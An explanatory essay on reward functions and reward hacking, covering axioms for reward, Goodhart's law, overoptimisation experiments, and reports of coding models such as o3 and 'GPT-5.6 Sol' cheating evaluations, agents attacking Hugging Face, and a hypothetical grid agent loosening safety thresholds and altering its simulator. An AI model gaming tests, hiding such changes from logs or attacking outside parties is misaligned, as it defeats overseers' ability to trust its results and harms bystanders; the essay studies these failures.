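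1/(1+γ) × *t*A + γ/(1+γ) × B ~ 1/(1+γ) × *t*B + γ/(1+γ) × A

This is easier to read in terms of utility, where it becomes

u(*t*A) − u(*t*B) = γ × (u(A) − u(B))

So putting the same step in front of A and B can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it or otherwise change it.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the case γ = 1 with two equally likely histories, one of which must be delayed by a step. Suppose a coin toss will give a traveller either a week in Venice or a week in hospital, and before the toss she must add a day of waiting to one of them. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two choices, however much she prefers Venice. Her chance of having to wait is the same either way, so if Venice is worth 10, hospital 2 and the wait −1, delaying Venice gives an average of (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 and delaying hospital gives (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

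If she is impatient and γ is 1/2, at even odds she would rather put off the hospital than Venice. Under the axiom, the delayed week is twice as likely as the other, which offsets this preference. Delaying Venice makes it worth −1 + 5 = 4, for an average of 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 2 = 10/3. Delaying the hospital makes it worth −1 + 1 = 0, for an average of 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10, which is also 10/3.

Many people would break this axiom. A day spent looking forward to Venice is more pleasant than a day spent dreading hospital, so someone might prefer to wait for Venice even when the two are equally likely. We could describe these as different kinds of day, but then the description of a day has to include what the traveller expects to happen next.

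The preferences over the patient's tablets also violate the axiom. After iron in the morning, calcium is the better evening tablet, so the axiom implies that an evening of calcium is better than an evening of iron when each is considered on its own. After calcium in the morning, iron is the better evening tablet, so the axiom implies the opposite.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward *r* for which

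u(*t* followed by *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*)

for every step *t* and history *h*, with more utility meaning a more preferred history and lotteries ranked by their average. The discount γ comes out of the preferences along with the reward, and it can be different for different steps. Someone who uses a single discount factor for convenience has therefore made an assumption about what they want.

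### Goals that the axioms exclude

The theorem implies that the reward hypothesis is true if and only if all goals satisfy the axioms. Some goals do not, because preferences can be incomplete. The trader cannot rank Lisbon against staying near her parents, whereas a total reward always ranks one option higher or ranks the two equally.

Limits on averages are another problem. Suppose the owner of a delivery van wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average emissions to 1 kg a day or less.

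| Policy | Average earnings | Average emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the fast route | £100 | 2 kg |
| Always take the slow route | £40 | 0 kg |
| Toss a fair coin each day | £70 | 1 kg |

Tossing a coin is the best she can do, and if she also needs at least £60 a day, taking the same route every day won't meet her requirements. We could try to express the goal as a single reward by charging her for emissions, but no price makes tossing a coin the only best policy. At £30 per kg, both routes are worth £40, so tossing a coin ties with taking the fast route every day, which breaks the limit. At any lower price the best policy is always to take the fast route, and at any higher price it is always to take the slow one.

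Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can violate independence. The owner prefers the coin to the fast route, because the fast route is over the limit. Suppose that, whichever she picks, the van has a one in two chance of having to take the slow route anyway. The coin then averages £55 and 0.5 kg, and the fast route £70 and 1 kg. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the fast route, even though the same chance of the slow route was added to both options. Her goal also violates continuity. She ranks the coin above the slow route and the slow route above the fast one, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin and the fast route to be exactly as good as the slow route. But every such mixture is over the limit, so she ranks it below the slow route.

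An agent needs memory to act on some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Suppose it wants a high average total but dislikes variance. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds the opposite of what chance gave it, its total is always 1. The second policy is better if the penalty per unit of variance is more than 2, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first number. This goal violates the fifth axiom, and adding the first number to the state removes the violation, as with the tablets.

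*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, certain risk-averse tasks, and certain modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. These proofs are consistent with the mathematics of Bowling and colleagues, and the disagreement is about how to describe the result. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that the van's owner has an incoherent goal, since her choice flips when we mix in something irrelevant. But regulators routinely set limits on average emissions, and drivers understand them. Sutton's wording covers everything we mean by goals, so the critics seem to be right about the hypothesis as he stated it. A narrower hypothesis, about goals that satisfy the five axioms, is a theorem.

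### Keeping several scores

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but object to representing it as a single number. Silver and colleagues had listed several possible rewards for their squirrel, including survival time, reproductive success and the avoidance of pain. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a real squirrel cares about several such things at once. They want the reward to be a vector, or list of numbers, with a separate score for each objective.

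Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this, saying that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But weights cannot pick out every sensible compromise. Suppose a kitchen robot can leave the kitchen spotless but make a terrible noise, scoring 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet; do nothing, scoring 0 and 10; or work gently, scoring 4 and 4. If cleanliness has weight *w* and quiet has weight 1 − *w*, the first two options score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), and one of these is always at least 5. Working gently scores 4 whatever the weights are, so the robot never chooses it, even if the household finds both of the other options unbearable.

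One reply is to use a scalar that is not a weighted sum. If the robot's reward at the end of each evening is the lower of its two scores, the gentle policy earns 4 and the extremes earn 0. This again relies on memory, because the robot has to keep track of both scores during the evening. The household also has to decide whether it cares about each evening or only about long-run averages. If only the averages matter, the robot could alternate between the extremes and average 5 on both scores, which is better than working gently every night.

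Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic goals, where one objective has absolute priority, as when no amount of cleanliness can make up for any loss of safety. These goals violate continuity, as do the preferences of the trader who would accept no risk of death. Giving safety a very large weight approximates absolute priority, but the robot will still risk safety for a cleaner floor if the loss is unlikely enough.

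Their most practical argument is that an agent that has kept its scores apart can learn about several trade-offs at once, so if the household has a baby and suddenly cares much more about quiet, the agent can switch almost immediately to a suitable policy. An agent that has only seen the combined number has no record of which part came from the noise. The argument from biology is less convincing. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. But this shows that animals compute with several signals, and a single utility function could still describe their choices.

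A robot with a list of separate scores still needs a rule for choosing between a cleaner floor and a quieter evening. If that rule satisfies the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a single utility function can represent it. So anyone who thinks scalars are wrong in principle has to reject one of the axioms. Someone who just wants a robot that adapts when its owners change their minds can keep the scores separate without taking a position on the axioms.

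*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asks the field to loosen its commitment to the reward hypothesis and to two habits, modelling environments more carefully than agents and treating learning as finding a solution to a task. On this view, reinforcement learning is the scientific study of agents, and an agent that maximises a reward is one important special case. The hypothesis would then be a modelling choice that researchers make only where the axioms are plausible.

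### What a reward of 7 means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026), who both worked on the earlier two-state result, borrow a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. They suggest treating a reward as a form whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces.

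A reward of 7, then, means nothing by itself. It could be the best reward an agent ever gets, or the worst if every other reward is 100. Even complete sequences of rewards can't be ranked until we know how to add the rewards up. Abel and Ho ask what the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 means. Without discounting, it adds up to 5, so it ranks above 3, 0, 0, 0. If each step counts half as much as the one before, it adds up to 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2, and 3, 0, 0, 0 ranks higher because it still adds up to 3.

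Abel and Ho compare this to utility, whose scale and zero point are arbitrary. Rewards are less flexible when the length of a task can vary. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 at every step until it finds the exit, so it hurries. If we add 2 to every reward, it gets +1 for each step it stays inside, and it will never leave. Under Bowling and colleagues' theorem, we can therefore rescale the reward but not shift it. We can double every reward, which turns the 7 into 14, but adding 2 to every reward, which turns the 7 into 9, may change the goal.

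Some extra rewards can be added without changing the best policy. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours motivates herself with a smaller goal, to beat the previous day's time. If she gets a point for every minute she improves and loses nothing for getting slower, her best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever, much like the vacuum robot that dumps its dirt. If she also loses a point for every minute she slows, the gains and losses cancel out over any cycle. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards must take this form, a difference between the scores of successive states, to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

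The marathon rewards with and without the extra points have the same meaning in Abel and Ho's sense, since they lead to the same best behaviour. They may still differ in how quickly a learner finds that behaviour, which is often why designers add such points. Markov rewards let a program work out the value of a policy efficiently, one step at a time, but temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "visit A before B", can express goals that they cannot. People also have to choose how to state a goal. Abel and Ho observe that eating out less and cooking at home more are roughly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for, because one can start by thinking of a dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid.

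## A racing boat that circles for points, and objectives that miss the intention

Even when a reward could express a goal, designers may write down a different reward. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course.

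In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

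### Where the score and the race came apart

A proxy objective is the objective a system is given in place of what its designers want. Here the designers wanted the boat to win a race, but its objective was to score points. Following the course serves both goals roughly equally well, because the targets lie along it. However, the targets reappear, so a boat can keep collecting points without getting any closer to the finish.

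Suppose a game lasts a minute, and a boat that races to the finish hits 30 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 300. If the lagoon's three targets reappear every five seconds, a boat circling there hits 36 and scores 360. If they take ten seconds to reappear, the circling boat scores only 180, so an agent trained to maximize points would race. The objective would still be faulty, but the designers would see no sign of it in the agent's behavior.

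DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that guides an agent toward a goal. When the boat circled, no losses cancelled its gains, as with the marathon runner's points for beating her previous time.

The agent's learning worked. If intelligence means achieving one's objectives, the agent was clever when judged by points but hopeless when judged by the race. Russell and Norvig's dumping robot had the same fault, but they thought of that loophole themselves, whereas the racing agent found its loophole by trial and error.

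Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its games, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer what such games usually reward. They also saw that the last approach could fail if an agent learned from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and applied this to a setting where leaving the road matters a great deal.

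### Wiener, Midas and Goodhart

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in the subtitle of an article in *Science*, that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". The boat's strategy was unforeseen, but how quickly the agent developed it hardly mattered, because nothing was at stake and Clark and Amodei could watch what it was doing. Speed matters much more when a machine acts in the world faster than people can check it.

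People often compare the problem to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. The comparison fits best when a designer leaves something out. It fits the boat less well, because Midas did want gold, but nobody wanted the boat to hit targets for their own sake. Russell adds the story of a genie who grants three wishes, in which the third wish is always used to undo the first two. OpenAI could still undo its mistake by changing the reward and training the boat again. Russell fears that a more capable machine would act in advance to make sure it achieved the objective it already had.

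Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and traces many of the ideas to Donald Campbell in 1969 and to Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Taken literally, the adage is too strong, since a school exam can stay a fairly good measure of what pupils know even though they study for it. To know when a measure will fail, we have to look at how optimisation affects it.

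### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose an editor asks a language model for several drafts of a letter and keeps the one an automatic marker scores highest. The drafts' true quality follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The marker's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the results are as follows.

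| Number of drafts | Score of the winning draft | True quality of the winning draft | True quality of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The errors average zero over all the drafts, but not over the winners, because a draft is more likely to win if the marker overrates it. Half of each winning score is error. Gao and colleagues give the general rule, which for averages of zero is

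expected true quality = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here X is the true quality, Z is the error and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, four-fifths of the winning score would be error.

The editor still does better with a thousand drafts than with ten. This kind of noise makes the winning score misleading, but further selection becomes harmful only if the marker overrates some particular kind of draft.

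*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example of this. A model gives a good answer (true value 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. Each answer's score is 0.6 times its true value plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. If the feature is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, the good answer scores 0.54, the mediocre one 0.36 and the bad one 0.64. The two common answers are ranked correctly, but the rare bad one gets the highest score.

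An editor who takes the first answer gets an average true value of 0.74. Taking the highest-scoring of four answers raises this to 0.84, mostly by replacing mediocre answers with good ones. Taking the highest-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that the hundred include the bad answer, which always scores highest. The average score of the chosen answer still rises, from 0.45 to 0.54 to 0.63. The boat's lagoon is like the bad answer. A player who is trying to race will seldom circle there, so the score looks sound until something searches for whatever scores highest.

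### Gao and colleagues' experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models. They studied reward models, which are networks that learn from human or AI judgements to give another model's outputs a numerical score. Developers then use the score as a reward to train a chat model.

Measuring people's real opinion of the outputs at every stage would have taken far too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

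Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, as the editor's marker does. Reinforcement learning instead uses the proxy's scores to gradually change the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers call this over-optimisation.

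They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks when *d* is α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

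They think noise like the marker's accounts for part of the gap between the two scores, but noise alone could not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

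Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores. The larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

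The gold model is itself a stand-in, so the experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the judgements it learned from, but not how far those judgements depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A model that learns straight from "this answer is better than that one" can still fit the comparisons too closely, so the problem does not come from having an explicit number to maximise.

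Other researchers have tried to make the proxy more robust. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reduces over-optimisation by combining several reward models. Developers can also collect new judgements on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that *k* rounds of this add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

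Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, if M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimisation, and continuing risks making the answers worse. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

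They tested this over the same range of M, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of up to 4 billion. The highest gold score at each M fitted the predicted curve closely. A curve based on log M, without the square root, fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason before they judge with ones that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests, but usually lost this advantage once a language model was trained against them. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work when a model is learning to produce whatever it scores highly. Larger judges gave better results, though these were again measured by a learned gold model.

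### Coding models that go for the test

Coding tasks do not avoid these difficulties. A program can run the code and measure the result without a learned judge, but the measurement is still a proxy. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way its designers did not intend, became common in the coding and reasoning models of 2025.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on HCAST, a broader set. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), hacks were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. This may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR saw similar behaviour in other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

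The table in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* lists hacks in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, or 30.4%, but the rate varied greatly between tasks. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It hacked all 21 runs by computing the answer beforehand and storing it, so the program only appeared fast.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project on an AI safety course, found reward hacking in all ten runs of a similar task. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but describing the situation more fully reduced it to three runs in ten. A change of wording can therefore have a large effect, although ten runs is a small sample and another language model judged them.

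Hacking was still common a year later. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. METR also collected incidents from companies' private reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Such collections show the range of what models do, but they don't give a single rate across developers, because each developer looks for different things in different tests.

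### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

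| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Each of these ways of counting has a drawback. Counting every cheating run as a failure may underrate Sol, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Counting those runs as successes measures how well Sol gets a passing mark, which is useful to someone worried about what it can get past its overseers but is little help to a company that wants to know whether it can write the software. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

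METR (2026) does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol's software abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

METR needs some idea of what a task was meant to accomplish even to decide which runs contain cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one run, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator who counted only passes would have mistaken this for programming skill, much as Clark and Amodei's benchmark would have ranked the circling boat above one that finished the race.

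In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys. The boat's pursuit of points had harmed nothing outside its game, but these agents attacked a company that had no part in the test.

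### Can better measures solve the problem?

Perhaps each of these measures had a fault that could have been fixed. CoastRunners' designers could have rewarded progress along the course, and test designers can hide the scoring function. Larger reward models and more data let developers optimise further before quality falls. On this view, a measure only has to correctly rank the behaviour that the system will come up with, as AlphaZero's reward did.

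Other researchers see reward hacking as a lasting consequence of optimising any incomplete measure. If Russell is right that people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly, the problem will recur. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who treat the sparse and inconsistent feedback used to train reward models as a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering defect.

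In a mathematical treatment of the problem, Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward. Aouad and colleagues note that, apart from trivial cases, this requires the proxy to rank policies in the same order as the true reward. Almost every imperfect proxy therefore has a loophole in principle. The result does not show whether a system will find the loophole or how much harm it would do. Marklund and colleagues have since proved a theorem about how much information a safe objective needs.

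Gao and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than the individual cases because the researchers kept each proxy fixed and varied only the amount of optimisation. The same reward model improved the answers under light optimisation and made them worse under heavy optimisation, which suggests that the fault does not lie in the measure alone. But better proxies delayed the decline, so patching works up to a point. Whether it works well enough depends on whether people can improve their measures as fast as systems get better at exploiting them, and past cases cannot settle that.

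The boat had no concept of a race, but after o3 and Sol it is hard to maintain that understanding its instructions would keep a system from exploiting loopholes. However, we cannot infer from these failures that every measure fails, because people seldom write reports about the ones that worked.

It is also hard to tell whether a patch has worked. If detected hacking becomes rarer, the model may have stopped hacking or learned to hide it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It said it could become more concerned about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

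Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence about how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to find out, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The answers would also be relevant to whether trained models pursue reward at all, since a model can exploit a score out of habit without having a high score as its goal.

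## A coding agent that runs an energy grid, and how much information a safe objective needs

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm, and designers can often patch a faulty score once they see how a system exploits it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a faulty objective would lead to catastrophe, and how much a designer would have to tell the machine to prevent it.

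In their example, an electricity company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

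Suppose 18 of last year's 20 outages were protective shutdowns. Better maintenance might have prevented five outages, while looser thresholds would have prevented all 18. The company can forbid changes to the thresholds and the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible fault in advance.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The true reward in the model, r\*, scores each outcome from −1 to 1 according to what the designer wants. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward, r̂. An outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. The agent knows how likely each outcome is under each policy, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer cares about that policy's expected true reward.

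Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly. The grid company's score is consequentialist. If the company instead trained the agent to copy its engineers' changes, the objective would be deontological. An agent that copied the engineers well would leave the simulator alone, but it would not run the grid much better than they do.

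A designer who scores outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Russell and Norvig likewise advise measuring whether the floor is clean instead of measuring the cleaning. But an agent that is free to choose its methods may choose ones nobody would have approved.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because an outcome includes the logs. The company could score only outcomes and still give a low score to any history whose logs record a change to the simulator. The agent could then score well by changing the simulator and keeping the change out of the logs.

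### Two ways of acting without information

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The upper baseline, V₀, is the best average true reward that can be earned by a policy that reflects no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A coding agent that types at random will hardly ever get a change accepted, so the company will keep running the grid as before.

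For the lower baseline, the agent knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, such as the scores an untrained network gives to camera images. A superintelligent robot with this reward would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and the result might look nothing like the world we know.

The catastrophe threshold, T, lies between the baselines, and an average true reward below T counts as catastrophic. A malicious agent that minimised the true reward could do worse than the lower baseline, but Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that cause harm as a side effect.

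### The theorem

They measure how much information the proxy contains about the true reward as the mutual information between the two, in bits. If the agent builds its proxy from a designer's message of *k* bits, the mutual information cannot exceed *k*. Each answer about which of two outputs is better carries at most one bit, so 100,000 answers, the number Gao and colleagues used, carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

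Theorem 1 says that if the agent's average true reward is at least T, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(T ‖ *q*)

Here I is the mutual information, and *q* is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses *p*, the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability *q*:

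D(T ‖ *q*) = T log₂(T/*q*) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − *q*))

A simplified case shows why the bound multiplies D by 1/*p*. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and we sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups. The agent can reach only one group, and the designer does not know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome top in enough of the groups. Identifying a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits per group, while identifying one with 50% probability takes about 4, or about 4,000 bits for all 1,000 groups.

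D is thus the information needed for each group, and 1/*p* is the number of groups. Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy to a contingency plan, which has to list many safe outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

### How many bits is too many?

If T is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, then

D = 0.5 log₂ 500 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98

If no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The table gives the bound for other values, with T still at 0.5.

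| *q* | D | *p* = one in a thousand | *p* = one in a billion | *p* = one in 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 92 bytes | 92 megabytes | 92 petabytes |
| 0.001 | 3.98 bits | 498 bytes | 498 megabytes | 498 petabytes |
| 10^−100 | 165 bits | 21 kilobytes | 21 gigabytes | 21 exabytes |

Half a gigabyte is roughly the text of 500 long novels. Nobody could write that much by hand for one grid, but language models learn from far more text. The bound becomes prohibitive only with more extreme values, which Marklund and colleagues expect in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome, with its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

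The terabyte figure is open to question because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one in a shared list, however long its full description is. For D to reach a terabyte with T at 0.5, *q* would have to be about 2^−16,000,000,000,000.

Such a number is not absurd, because almost every random string of that length is gibberish rather than the record of a working grid. But a short rule, such as "the logs must make sense", would exclude nearly all the gibberish. The theorem does not allow for such rules, because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent.

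### Kettles, and what a model already knows

Under that assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is terrible learns nothing about a blackout an hour later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem to address it. They sort outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group, but not at all from one group to another. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

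They expect *p* to remain tiny. They consider an environment in which each policy leads to one outcome with certainty, and assume that if an agent can reach one outcome in a group, it can reach them all. A group is then exactly as attainable as any outcome in it, so grouping does not lower the bound.

That assumption fails for details that the agent cannot control and nobody cares about. Suppose each history records which of 30 households boil a kettle at noon, and each household's choice is like a coin toss. No agent can bring about a particular pattern with a probability above 1 in 2^30, about one in a billion. But the company does not care which pattern occurs, so we can put all the patterns in one group. If the agent can reliably control everything else that matters, *p* then rises to nearly 1 and, with the numbers above, the bound falls from 4 billion bits to 4 bits.

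With a bound of 4 bits, this theorem no longer shows that a safe objective is hard to write, though it may still be hard. The argument therefore depends on how many situations the agent might face in which its designer's wishes do not follow from their wishes in other situations. An agent confined to ordinary grid maintenance may face few of these, while one that can remake the world may face a great many.

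A model that has learned human concepts probably generalises better than either theorem allows. It can read about power stations and dams, learn why engineers leave safety margins, and apply that lesson to a grid, even if these cases belong in different groups. This information still counts towards the bound, but people supplied it in their writing before the designer started work.

But a model can understand its instructions and still exploit a faulty score, as o3 and Sol did. Its concepts are also likely to be least reliable in situations unlike its training data.

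### Redrawing the baselines

In a follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose different baselines. In an early version of the theorem paper, they had defined the lower baseline by an agent with an unrelated goal. They now consider this a problem because it is not obvious what such an agent would achieve. They also point out that random actions are harmful in some environments.

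The new upper baseline is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower baseline is the value of a history that carries no information about what people want and has the simplest possible probability distribution. In the game Minecraft, where people build cities out of blocks, random blocks might fill the world in such a history. The city would be gone, but the world would probably not contain anything the designer detests, such as buildings shaped like giant spiders.

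A result is η-catastrophic if it falls short of the upper baseline by at least a fraction η of the difference between the two baselines. In one toy example, the upper baseline is about 7.8 and the lower one is 0, so a result of about 3.9 or less is half-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase does some harm, but loses only a tiny fraction of the difference.

What counts as simplest depends on the programming language, as it did for AIXI. Marklund and colleagues expect all commonly used languages to give similar answers, and they consider a language pathological if it makes the ideal city the simplest state.

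The follow-up also gives a reason to question another assumption of the theorems, that knowing which outcomes an agent can reach doesn't help us predict which ones people like. People want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. This link may not be very important for an agent that could arrange matter in almost any way, but it is for one that can change only a little of the world.

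### Omitted attributes and wrong trade-offs

In an earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a similar conclusion without counting bits. They model the world as a list of attributes that people always want more of, and give the agent an objective that mentions only some of them. In their example, a website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100 because attention is limited.

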